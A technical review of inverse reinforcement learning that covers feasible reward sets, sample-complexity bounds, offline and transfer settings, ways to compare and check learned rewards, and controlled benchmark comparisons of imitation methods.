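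where $V$ is any function of the state and the step, and $c$ is any non-negative function. The first two terms are potential shaping, and the last makes actions that the expert never takes worse by any chosen amount. In the discounted two-state example, suppose the expert always heads for R. Setting $V(L)=9$, $V(R)=10$ and $c=0.9$ gives the true reward, and setting everything to zero gives the zero reward.

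The formula contains no maximisation, so a learner who has estimated the transitions and listed the expert's actions can choose any $V$ and $c$ and compute a feasible reward without solving an inner problem. The target is also unambiguous, because the transitions and the expert's policy completely determine the set of feasible rewards. A user who wants one reward still has to choose it from the set.

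Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define accuracy through the Hausdorff distance between the true set $\mathcal R$ and its estimate $\hat{\mathcal R}$:

$$\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\;\sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and step, and all rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. The first part is large if some feasible reward is far from every reward in the estimate, and the second is large if the estimate includes a reward far from every feasible one. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

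This definition does not suit inconsistent experts. Like the exact-optimality conditions in inverse optimisation, it excludes the true reward of the two-state expert, who sometimes takes each action in each state.

### Where the factors in the minimax bound come from

The 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues assumes a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state, action and step the learner asks about. This is stronger access than expert resets, because it also covers states the expert never visits. Even then, and even if the expert's policy is known, some problems require on average at least

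$$\frac{1}{1024}\cdot\frac{T^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\delta+\tfrac15S\Big)$$

samples from any PAC algorithm. A simple algorithm, US-IRL, achieves the same rate up to constants and logarithms. It samples every state, action and step equally often until its confidence intervals are narrow enough.

The factors follow from how errors spread. If the learner knows which actions the expert takes, the distance between the two sets is at most

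$$2\max_{s,a,t}\,(T-t+1)\,\big\|p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $p$ and $\hat p$ are the true and estimated transition probabilities. An error in the transitions matters more when the future value it multiplies is larger, and that value can be as large as the number of steps left. The total error in each estimated distribution therefore has to be below about $\varepsilon/(2T)$. Estimating a distribution over $S$ outcomes to within $x$ takes on the order of $(S+\log(1/\delta))/x^2$ samples, which gives $T^2(S+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ for each combination of state, action and step. There are $SAT$ combinations. If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and $T^3$ becomes $T^2$.

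Learning every feasible reward at once adds the second factor of $S$, because the learner must estimate the whole distribution of $s'$ to cover every $V$. For a single known $V$, it would only have to estimate one average, $\mathbb E[V(s')]$, and the number of samples needed for that does not depend on $S$.

For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is 8.7 million samples, or about 870 for each combination of state, action and step. The upper bound for US-IRL is about 3.9 trillion. The two bounds scale the same way, but they differ by a factor of about 450,000 in this example, so they are of little use for planning how much data to collect.

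Metelli and colleagues' first bound, from 2021, lacked the extra factor of $S$. It grew with $SA/(1-\gamma)^4$ when the source and target discounts were equal, but it required accuracy only for one pair of rewards fixed in advance. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reviews a separate line of work that doesn't use the feasible set, including Komanduru and Honorio's study of experts whose action beats every alternative by a fixed margin.

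Restricting rewards to depend only on the state, a common remedy for ambiguity, can make the estimation problem worse. Suppose an expert chooses an action that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and to state Y otherwise, over an alternative that leads to each with probability 0.5. X must then be at least as good as Y. If the 0.501 is estimated as 0.499, Y must instead be at least as good as X. The true set of rewards includes a reward of 1 in X and $-1$ in Y, but the closest reward in the estimated set is zero in both, a distance of 1. Metelli and colleagues show that this can happen however small the estimation error is, and that requiring a margin or the same reward at every step has similar effects.

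### Exploring without a generative model

Most learners can't ask about arbitrary states. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider one that has to walk to each state from a fixed start, where it can then ask the expert which action to take. Their algorithm, AceIRL, works in rounds:

1. Compute how uncertain the reward still is at each state, action and step, from the number of visits so far.
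2. Find a policy that will reduce this uncertainty.
3. Run it for several episodes, update the estimates, and stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

In the greedy version, the second step treats the uncertainty as a reward and plans to maximize it. For rewards between 0 and 1, this version needs on the order of $T^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which matches uniform sampling with a generative model under the same accuracy requirement. Like the 2021 bound, this bound has no extra factor of $S$ and does not guarantee accuracy for all rewards at once.

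The full version predicts how much the uncertainty will fall and ignores policies that are clearly not optimal. Its bound improves when the best action is much better than the second best. But it has to solve a convex program in each round and call another IRL algorithm to supply a feasible reward. The choice of that algorithm matters because if it returns a reward of zero everywhere, every policy looks optimal and the full version can't ignore any of them.

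The table gives the number of samples needed to bring the loss below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies, averaged over 50 runs:

| Environment | Generative model, uniform sampling | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths, 50 episodes per round | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four paths, 200 episodes per round | 1,900 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
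| Chain, 1 episode per round | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld, 1 episode per round | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

On the four paths, the greedy version did worse than random exploration, even though only the greedy version has a good worst-case bound. The full version still needed almost six times as many samples there as the generative model. In the small gridworld, active exploration made no difference.

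### Is inverse reinforcement learning harder than reinforcement learning?

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) conclude in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that it is not much harder. They learn the reward mapping, the function that uses the formula above to turn each pair $(V,c)$ into a reward. Two mappings are close if, for every pair, the resulting rewards give similar values to a chosen evaluation policy. This requirement is stronger than closeness in Hausdorff distance, because rewards with the same $(V,c)$ have to match. It is also more practical, because errors count only in states that the evaluation policy visits.

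Their offline algorithm, RLP, estimates the transitions and the expert's actions by counting. It then subtracts a penalty from the formula wherever there are few data, so that each estimated reward is, with high probability, never higher than the true one. Without this, a reward could be accurate along the expert's path and far too high somewhere else, and a planner would go there. RLP needs on the order of

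$$\frac{T^4\,S\,C^*\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is an average over states and steps of how much more often the evaluation policy visits each state-action pair than the log does. It is infinite if the log misses a pair that the policy visits. $\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of distinct functions $V$ under consideration, and $\log\mathcal N$ is at most about $S$.

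If the dataset contains only expert demonstrations and the user cares only about values along the expert's path, then $C^*=1$ and $T^4$ becomes $T^3$. In that case, with 100 states, 20 steps and an error of 1 in the value, the leading term is about 80 million episodes for all possible rewards and about 11 million for a list of a million candidate rewards, ignoring constants. Apart from the $\log\mathcal N$ factor, the rate resembles that of ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

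The online algorithm, RLE, explores first and then runs RLP on the data it collected. It needs on the order of $T^4SA\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but the theorem assumes $\varepsilon\le T^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about $10^{-28}$. The theorem therefore shows how the number of episodes grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but doesn't give a usable number for any realistic accuracy.

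The samples and computation IRL needs depend on what counts as a solution. Finding one feasible reward is trivial because a reward of zero everywhere is always feasible. Finding all of them is about as hard as reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores without knowing the reward and must then be able to plan for any reward. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that reward-free exploration and their version of IRL have the same worst-case rate. These results are consistent with the exponential lower bound for nested algorithms because the tree in that proof has exponentially many states.

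### What a log can and cannot determine

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study what can still be learned when the log leaves out part of the environment. They first relax the definition of a feasible reward so that the expert only has to earn the highest return from the starting states. Its behaviour in states it never reaches then no longer matters. Feasibility still can't be determined from the log alone, because it also depends on where untried actions would have led.

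They therefore aim for two other sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with the log, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between them, and no log with the same coverage can narrow the range further.

The two-state example shows how wide this range can be. Suppose an expert starts in L, moves to R and stays there, and the log contains nothing else:

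| Reward | Sub-feasible | Truly feasible | Super-feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in R, 0 in L | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, plus 0.5 for moving from R | no | yes | yes |
| 1 in L, 0 in R | no | no | yes |

The second reward fails the strict test because, as far as we can tell from the log, moving from R might leave the agent in R with a reward of 1.5 at every step. The third reward is the opposite of the truth, but it is still consistent with the log, because if staying in L also led to R, the expert would have lost nothing by leaving. In a deterministic environment, one recorded case of an agent staying in L would exclude this reward. Exploratory data are therefore valuable even if the behaviour in them is poor. Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for logs that come only from a deterministic expert.

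The algorithm IRLO uses one log from the expert and another from a behaviour policy, which must sometimes take the expert's action in every state the expert visits. The number of expert trajectories needed does not depend on $\varepsilon$, because the expert log only has to include each state the expert visits at least once. If the rarest such state appears in 1% of trajectories, about 460 trajectories give a 99% chance of including it. Estimating the transitions from the behaviour log takes on the order of $T^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories if the log covers every state-action pair, plus enough to include every pair the behaviour policy can reach.

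The computation is much less demanding. Nobody can list all the rewards in either set, but IRLO can test a given reward by computing the highest and lowest Q-values that the possible transition models allow. This takes on the order of $TS^2A$ operations, or about a million in the example with 100 states.

With finite data, the true feasible set may not lie between IRLO's estimated inner and outer sets. A second algorithm, PIRLO, allows for error in the estimated transitions by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one. With high probability, the inner set then contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them. PIRLO needs more data for the same accuracy, but it is safer for checking whether a particular reward is feasible.

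### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states $S$. Reinforcement learning theorists often avoid this by assuming a linear Markov decision process, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The number of samples that ordinary reinforcement learning needs can then depend on $d$ instead of $S$. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption does not remove the dependence on $S$ when estimating the feasible set. Even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask for its action in any state, the number of expert samples has to grow in proportion to $S$.

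The reason is that a feasible reward must make the expert exactly optimal. For example, a one-step task might have 1,000 equally likely states, each with a fast and a slow action, and a reward of $\theta$ times speed. Every $\theta\ge0$ is feasible if the expert always picks the fast action, but only $\theta=0$ is feasible if it picks the slow action in a single state. The learner can't tell these cases apart without checking nearly every state. If the learner is given the expert's complete policy, on the order of $T^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough.

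Reward compatibility replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how badly a reward fits:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_E,r).$$

This is the expert's shortfall from the best possible return under $r$. The feasible set contains the rewards for which this shortfall is zero. In the task with 1,000 states, the expert who slips once has a shortfall of only 0.001 under $\theta=1$. A learner can estimate the expert's return from average features without knowing the policy, so rare states matter only in proportion to how often they occur.

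The algorithm built on this idea, CATY-IRL, explores the environment once and then classifies any reward the user proposes by comparing its estimated shortfall with a threshold. In linear problems, the number of samples it needs does not depend on $S$. With finitely many states and no linear structure, it needs on the order of $T^3SA(S+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

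However, computing the first term still requires solving the inner problem, because the best return under $r$ is the solution to a planning problem. CATY-IRL needs no new interaction with the environment for each reward, but it does have to plan again. This planning takes polynomial time with finitely many states or linear structure, so testing a few candidate rewards takes little compute. Searching for a good reward this way would amount to the nested procedure again, with a learned model in place of the environment.

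The threshold must also account for the scale of the reward. For the inconsistent two-state expert, the true reward has a shortfall of $9-6.40=2.60$. A reward of $-0.4$ in R would also pass a threshold just above that, because the best policy under it stays in L and earns 0, and the expert's shortfall is 2.56. Shrinking any reward shrinks its shortfall, so shortfalls can be meaningfully compared only between rewards of the same scale.

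### Experts who are inconsistent or suboptimal

If the expert receives an entropy bonus, its action probabilities carry information that the feasible set does not use. Every compatible reward equals $\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ plus shaping, so if the shaping is fixed and the transitions are known, the only error comes from estimating the log-probability. After $n$ visits to a state, the standard error of that estimate is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$ for an action with probability $p$. At temperature 1, reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 250 visits for $p=0.289$ and 9,900 for $p=0.01$. The number of visits again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, with an extra factor of about $1/p$ for rare actions.

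*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* extends this kind of analysis to continuous states and a finite set of actions. The method estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then picks one compatible reward by least squares, weighting states by how often the expert visits them. The theory allows for dependence between consecutive steps of a single long demonstration. It converts a bound on the policy's KL divergence from the expert into a bound on the reward error, with explicit rates for smooth Q-functions and one class of neural-network policies. It also gives a lower bound for the case where the shaping is fixed.

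When the transitions are unknown, approximating the transition operator with a limited set of functions and solving the resulting equations iteratively both add error. These guarantees bound the distance to the least-squares reward, which may differ from the expert's reward.

Other recent work drops the assumption that anyone demonstrates optimal behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that adding demonstrations from weaker experts to those of an optimal one can shrink the feasible set considerably. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need no optimal expert. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far its return falls short of the best. A reward is feasible if some function $v$ satisfies

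$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[v(s')]\ \text{ for all }s,a,\qquad(1-\gamma)\big(\mathbb E[v(s_0)]-\langle r,\mu^k\rangle\big)\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for all }k.$$

As in inverse optimisation, the constraints are linear, so a linear program can search the set in polynomial time. Adding a demonstrator may shrink the set but cannot enlarge it.

Let $\mu^*$ be the occupancy measure of an optimal policy under the true reward, and scale all occupancy measures and rewards to sum to one. One of the paper's recovery theorems states that, for every reward left in the set, the return of $\mu^*$ is below the best return by at most the smallest value of $\|\mu-\mu^*\|_1+\epsilon$, where $\mu$ ranges over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancy measures. This bound is often uninformative. The inconsistent two-state expert has a shortfall of 0.13 under the true reward, and its occupancy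 measure is 0.89 away from the optimal one, so the bound is 1.02, but no shortfall can exceed 1. The constraint itself is more informative. With $\epsilon=0.13$, it rules out splitting the reward equally between the two actions in L, because the expert's shortfall would then be 0.32.

A second theorem doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires the demonstrators to expose every seriously wrong reward and their declared limits to be nearly tight. Declaring too low a limit can exclude the true reward, as it would in the two-state program with $\epsilon=0.1$. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where their own bound approaches zero but maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error. All of these results assume the demonstrators' occupancy measures are known exactly, so they describe what could be learned from the data, but not how many trajectories are needed.

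### Guarantees for a new environment

Learning the feasible set accurately does not ensure that a reward from it will transfer. In the 2021 paper, Metelli and colleagues prove a transfer guarantee by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one. This assumption is very restrictive if rewards can depend on the action. One feasible reward gives 0 for the expert's action and $-1$ for any other, so its only optimal policy is to copy the expert's old actions in any environment. The assumption therefore holds only if the expert would behave identically in the new environment, and then cloning would transfer just as well.

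Their experiments used state-only rewards, which avoid this problem. In a small grid, an obstacle blocked the agent 80% of the time. When the obstacle became easier to pass, the cloned policy did worse, but the learned reward still led to optimal behaviour.

Entropy-regularised experts allow weaker assumptions. The earlier remedy of observing experts with different dynamics required knowing their policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this remedy to finite demonstrations with a PAC algorithm, and guarantees that the recovered reward transfers to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. In the two-state example, adding an expert for whom "stay" and "move" swap effects determines the reward up to a constant.

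*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates next. The learner tries each available option in turn, then picks the one it expects to be most informative. The error on the available dynamics depends on the number of independent reward directions that the demonstrations can reveal, not on the number of environments. On unseen dynamics, any directions that the demonstrations missed add a bias. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than passive selection. The proof requires a long initial phase of trying every option, although the method worked well without one. The results cover only linear rewards and finitely many environments, each with finitely many states.

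### Computation, oracles and neural networks

Almost none of the difficulty in these bounds is computational:

| Algorithm | Access it assumes | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| US-IRL | generative model | counts, then an explicit formula |
| AceIRL, greedy | episodes and expert queries | one planning problem per round |
| AceIRL, full | the same, plus an IRL algorithm | one convex program per round |
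| RLP | a log that covers the evaluation policy | counts, then an explicit formula |
| RLE | episodes and expert queries | an exploration policy, then RLP |
| IRLO | logs from the expert and a behaviour policy | $TS^2A$ operations per candidate reward |
| CATY-IRL | episodes and expert demonstrations | one planning problem per candidate reward |

All of these run in polynomial time for finite problems, not counting whichever IRL algorithm the full version of AceIRL calls. The strongest assumptions are about what the learner can sample. Junca and Leiva point out that much of the feasible-set literature assumes an oracle that can sample both the transitions and the expert's action in any state. Such an oracle is realistic when the expert is simulated, but rarely when the expert is a person.

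The bounds have little bearing on the deep-learning methods in the earlier sections. For the robot-arm grid with 64 million states and five actions, the lower bound is about $8\times10^{18}$ samples for 100-step tasks and an error of 0.1, assuming the dynamics are the same at every step. Adversarial methods and ML-IRL learn comparable simulated tasks in a few million steps. These results are consistent with the bound because it applies to the hardest possible dynamics and to recovering every feasible reward, while real arms move smoothly and these methods return only one reward.

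A network uses that smoothness to generalise between states, but it has no per-state visit counts from which to compute confidence intervals. The linear theory would apply to a network only if its features were fixed in advance and both the reward and the transitions were linear in them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes using the last hidden layer of a reward network as the features, but leaves this to future work. Even a valid sample bound would assume that training finds the best fit and that the planner solves its problem, and neither is certain in deep reinforcement learning.

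## Checking whether a cheaper method recovered the right reward

Sample bounds don't show whether a particular fit is right, so the user has to test it. Four checks are worth running in this order: measuring feature mismatch on held-out demonstrations, retraining a policy on the frozen reward, comparing the learned reward with a known one, and retraining after the dynamics change.

### Held-out features, then a fresh policy

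One check is to set aside some whole demonstrations before fitting and compare their average features with those of the fitted policy. The gap is hard to interpret without its standard error. In the two-state example, the discounted number of steps in R has a mean of 6.40 and a standard deviation of 0.94 per demonstration. Twenty held-out demonstrations give a standard error of 0.21, which is barely small enough to distinguish $\theta=1$ from 0.75 or 1.25. It also helps to compare features that the fit did not use.

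The mismatch can also be small when the reward is bad, as it was for the slow learner in the ML-IRL example at $\theta=3.20$. A new policy trained fully on that reward would spend 8.5 discounted steps in R.

The second check therefore freezes the learned reward and uses it to train a new policy from scratch, with several random seeds. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls it a relearning failure when policies trained this way perform poorly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case in a point maze. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards scored about −5, as good as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen rewards scored −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original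 policies made, but not on those a new policy makes while learning.

A bad score may also mean that the optimiser failed to find a good policy for the reward. Training the same learner on a known reward in the same environment helps to distinguish this from a wrong reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that one repaired reward, for glucose monitoring, produced worse policies when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning, and recommends keeping the original training length. That may give a usable policy, but a reward that fails under longer training has the wrong optimum, so a test of recovery should try several lengths. Both this paper and McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from feedback, so their failure rates may not apply to rewards learned from demonstrations.

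### Comparing the reward with a known one

The third check requires knowing the true reward. A user with real data can still do this check by choosing a plausible reward, simulating an expert who follows it, and running the method on the simulated demonstrations.

Plain correlation is a poor way to compare the two rewards. The shifted reward from the section on Q-functions is 0.5 for staying in L, 5 for moving from L, 1 for staying in R and −3.5 for moving from R. It produces exactly the expert's policy, yet its correlation with the true reward over the four state-action pairs is −0.66. The correlations that Chen and colleagues report for LFIRL and its competitors have this weakness because they compare rewards without removing shaping.

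Correlating whole-episode returns removes most of the effect of shaping, but only if every episode starts in the same state. Otherwise, adding the same large potential to one starting state in both rewards makes each return depend almost entirely on where the episode began. The correlation then approaches 1, however different the original rewards were, or −1 if the potentials have opposite signs. Rank correlation can also disagree with performance. In the linear-quadratic test by Sevriukov and colleagues, the method whose reward gave the best true return had the lowest rank correlation.

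Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent draws from fixed distributions of states and actions. Any potential cancels. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores positive rescaling. With uniform draws in the two-state example, both the true and the shifted reward become 0.45 for every transition into R and −0.45 for every transition into L, so their distance is 0.

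The choice of coverage matters a great deal. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true one except for a larger payoff near a spot behind the maze's wall. These are the EPIC distances from the true reward under three kinds of coverage:

| Reward | Random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Mixture | New policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
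| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Only the mixture reaches the spot often enough to expose Mirage.

EPIC also gives a loose upper bound on the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. In the two-state example, with equal coverage of the four transitions, the bound is about 450 times the EPIC distance. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the correlation exceeds 0.999.

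Later measures use the dynamics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are unreliable. Its own measure, DARD, takes the averages over transitions that can actually occur. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward instead of with the gap between the best and worst policies. Shaping can make a reward enormous without changing that gap. One version of their measure uses the standard form

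$$c(r)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

for any fixed policy $\pi$, then rescales each result to length 1 and measures the distance between them. This requires evaluating one policy, but not finding the best one. STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below. They also treat two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they divide the same expected reward among possible next states. EPIC doesn't do this in general, and it recognises the shifted reward here only because random actions lead to L and R equally often.

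Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC was less reliable in a continuous robot-arm task, where sampling noise made the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy 0.90 instead of 0. The distance to an unrelated random reward was 1.38, so the shaped copy was still correctly ranked as closer. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of computing distances from few sampled transitions.

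### Blocking the door

The last check is to change the dynamics and train again. For example, if the door out of L is blocked, moving from L leaves the agent in L. Under the true reward, both actions in L then give a reward of 0 and lead to the same state, so the agent chooses each with probability 0.5. Under the shifted reward, moving gives 4.5 more reward than staying, so the agent moves with probability $1/(1+e^{-4.5})=0.989$.

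Comparing returns reveals this error if a test starts in R, but not if every test starts in L, where all policies earn nothing. In R, the agent with the true reward stays with probability 0.96. The agent with the shifted reward leaves with probability 0.96, because it expects to collect 5 per step by pushing at the blocked door. Once it leaves, it can never come back. It earns about 1.0 in true reward, compared with 7.3 for the other agent. A transfer test should therefore compare action probabilities as well as returns, from several starting states.

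The shifted reward fails because its shaping is computed from each action's old destination. If the shaping had depended on the actual next state, the reward for a blocked move would be 0.5, the same as for staying, and the agent would again be indifferent. EPIC detects the problem only if its coverage includes the blocked move. Its distance rises from 0 to 0.75 when computed on the new transitions, and STARC's rises from 0 to 1.68 out of a possible 2.

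The change to the environment has to affect something that the reward might have got wrong. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) added a second goal block to a gridworld, and the learned reward still produced a good policy even though its outputs were distorted. According to the paper's analysis, the same reward would send an agent to an object that destroys the goal. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates error in the estimated reward from error in the estimated transitions of the new environment. Training on the known reward with the same transition data shows how much of a failure comes from the transitions.

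### Episodes that can end early

As the LS-IQ example showed, counting everything after the end of an episode as zero can make falling over attractive. Many implementations do this, so the sign of the learned reward can decide the result. Let $p$ be a discriminator's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert:

| Reward | Sign | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-p)$ | always positive | towards long episodes |
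| $\log p$ | always negative | towards ending early |
| $\log p-\log(1-p)$ | either | depends on the learned values |

With a discount of 0.99, the first reward can teach an agent to avoid a goal that ends the episode. When the agent is one step from the goal, an expert-like last step with $p=0.9$ gives a reward of 2.3. Staying away from the goal with $p=0.1$ gives only 0.105 per step, but the discounted total is 10.5. On a walking task, the same bias toward longer episodes keeps the robot upright, which looks like good imitation.

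*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can take either sign. The other remedy is to add an absorbing state after the end of every episode and learn its reward too. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that this makes the learner match how often the expert's episodes have ended, but requires changing the environment's code.

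*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that test whether a method is biased towards longer or shorter episodes. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a biased method does well on only one. On a larger benchmark, a constant reward is a useful baseline. If it scores well, a high score there is weak evidence that a method recovered the right reward. EPIC can't replace these checks because it ignores constants added to the reward, which are harmless in endless tasks but can reverse behaviour when ending the episode is worth zero.

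### Counting the cost

The count of environment steps should include every interaction, whether it is used to train the policy, update the reward, choose a stopping point or fill a pool of reference trajectories. A step also has to mean the same thing for each method. In Chen and colleagues' LFIRL plots, a step is a new interaction for online methods, but for offline methods it is a transition drawn from a stored dataset, and that transition may have been used before.

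Counting only environment steps favours methods that do more training per step, so gradient steps should also be counted, separately for the policy, value and reward networks. Counting only reward updates can also mislead. On the linear-quadratic task, Sevriukov and colleagues' sketch came close to ML-IRL's results with an order of magnitude fewer reward updates, but took about as long. Wall-clock time includes all of this work, but the comparison is fair only if the methods run on the same hardware and the clock stops when each reaches a given quality. A fast method can still need too much memory to be usable.

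The time reported for a staged method should include the first stage. On the smallest maze, LFIRL took 0.28 hours with a ready-made diffusion policy and 0.43 hours including the time to train that policy. On a block-pushing task, the first stage took 44% of the total time. Someone who fits several rewards to the same demonstrations can fairly divide the first-stage time among them. A comparison with methods that also return a policy should add the time for one full policy-training run to LFIRL's total.

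Tuning can take longer than all of this. A method that takes 2 hours per run but needs 13 trials takes 26 hours in total, while one that works the first time might take 10. Published tuning usually relies on the true reward to pick the best settings. A user without it has to pick them by held-out features or likelihood, and may end up with worse settings.

### Controlled comparisons

The largest controlled study is still *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. They sampled settings at random and reported the 95th percentile of performance for each choice, roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random trials. They measured performance as the average return during training, so agents that learned faster scored higher.

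In the study, normalising the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or hurt depending on the task. On tasks with variable episode lengths, $-\log(1-p)$ was by far the best reward without absorbing states, but it lost this advantage when absorbing states were added. The best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than for the policy, which is consistent with the small reward steps that ML-IRL's theory requires. Including the policy's action probability in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance, but the study measured imitation and not whether the reward transfers.

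Orsini and colleagues saw only minor gains from expert replay, whereas later experiments found that it sped up learning. The gains usually came with 16 to 64 times more learner data than expert data, and on Humanoid even one expert transition per 256 hurt performance. They suspect that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and gives expert transitions too much reward. Rankings also differed between human demonstrations and those from trained agents, so the many results based only on simulated experts may not carry over to human demonstrations.

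Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared several families in one codebase with equal tuning budgets. All the reward-learning methods used PPO, a standard policy optimiser. Average returns over five seeds included:

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
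| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |

GMMIL, which rewards similarity to the expert's data without training a discriminator, did best overall but used over 10 GB of memory, ten times as much as the others. On Walker, PPO reached only half the demonstrators' return even when trained on the true reward, so it probably limited every method that used it as the inner learner.

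No independent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank the families in this report on equal budgets. Sevriukov and colleagues came close in procedure and tuned each method separately, but they compared only variants of bilevel IRL. Chen and colleagues covered more families, but they were testing their own method, and their equal step budgets mix two kinds of step. Zhang and colleagues trained each method until it converged, which measures final quality but not how much training it took to get there.

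### Failure signs by family

| Family | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon and local planners | the reward changes when the horizon or starting plan changes | the reward is making up for what the planner leaves out |
| Reweighted trajectories | a few weights dominate, or the expert's features lie outside the pool's range | the pool lacks expert-like behaviour |
| Adversarial methods | returns swing during training, or only the original policy does well | the discriminator corrects one policy and is not a stable reward |
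| Single-loop likelihood methods | halving the reward step changes the answer | the policy lags behind the reward |
| Trust region corrections | a new policy scores below the one from the fit | the recorded reward no longer matches its policy |
| Expert resets | good results from expert states, poor ones from ordinary starts | the learner can't reach or return to the expert's path |
| Expert replay and pessimism | predicted return exceeds earned return, or small pushes cause failure | too little learner data near the expert's path |
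| Q-function methods | Q-values keep growing, or the decoded reward fails after a change in dynamics | weak regularisation, or dynamics mixed into the reward |
| Choice probabilities first | the reward depends on the probability floor or the anchor | rare actions, or a wrong assumption about the anchor |

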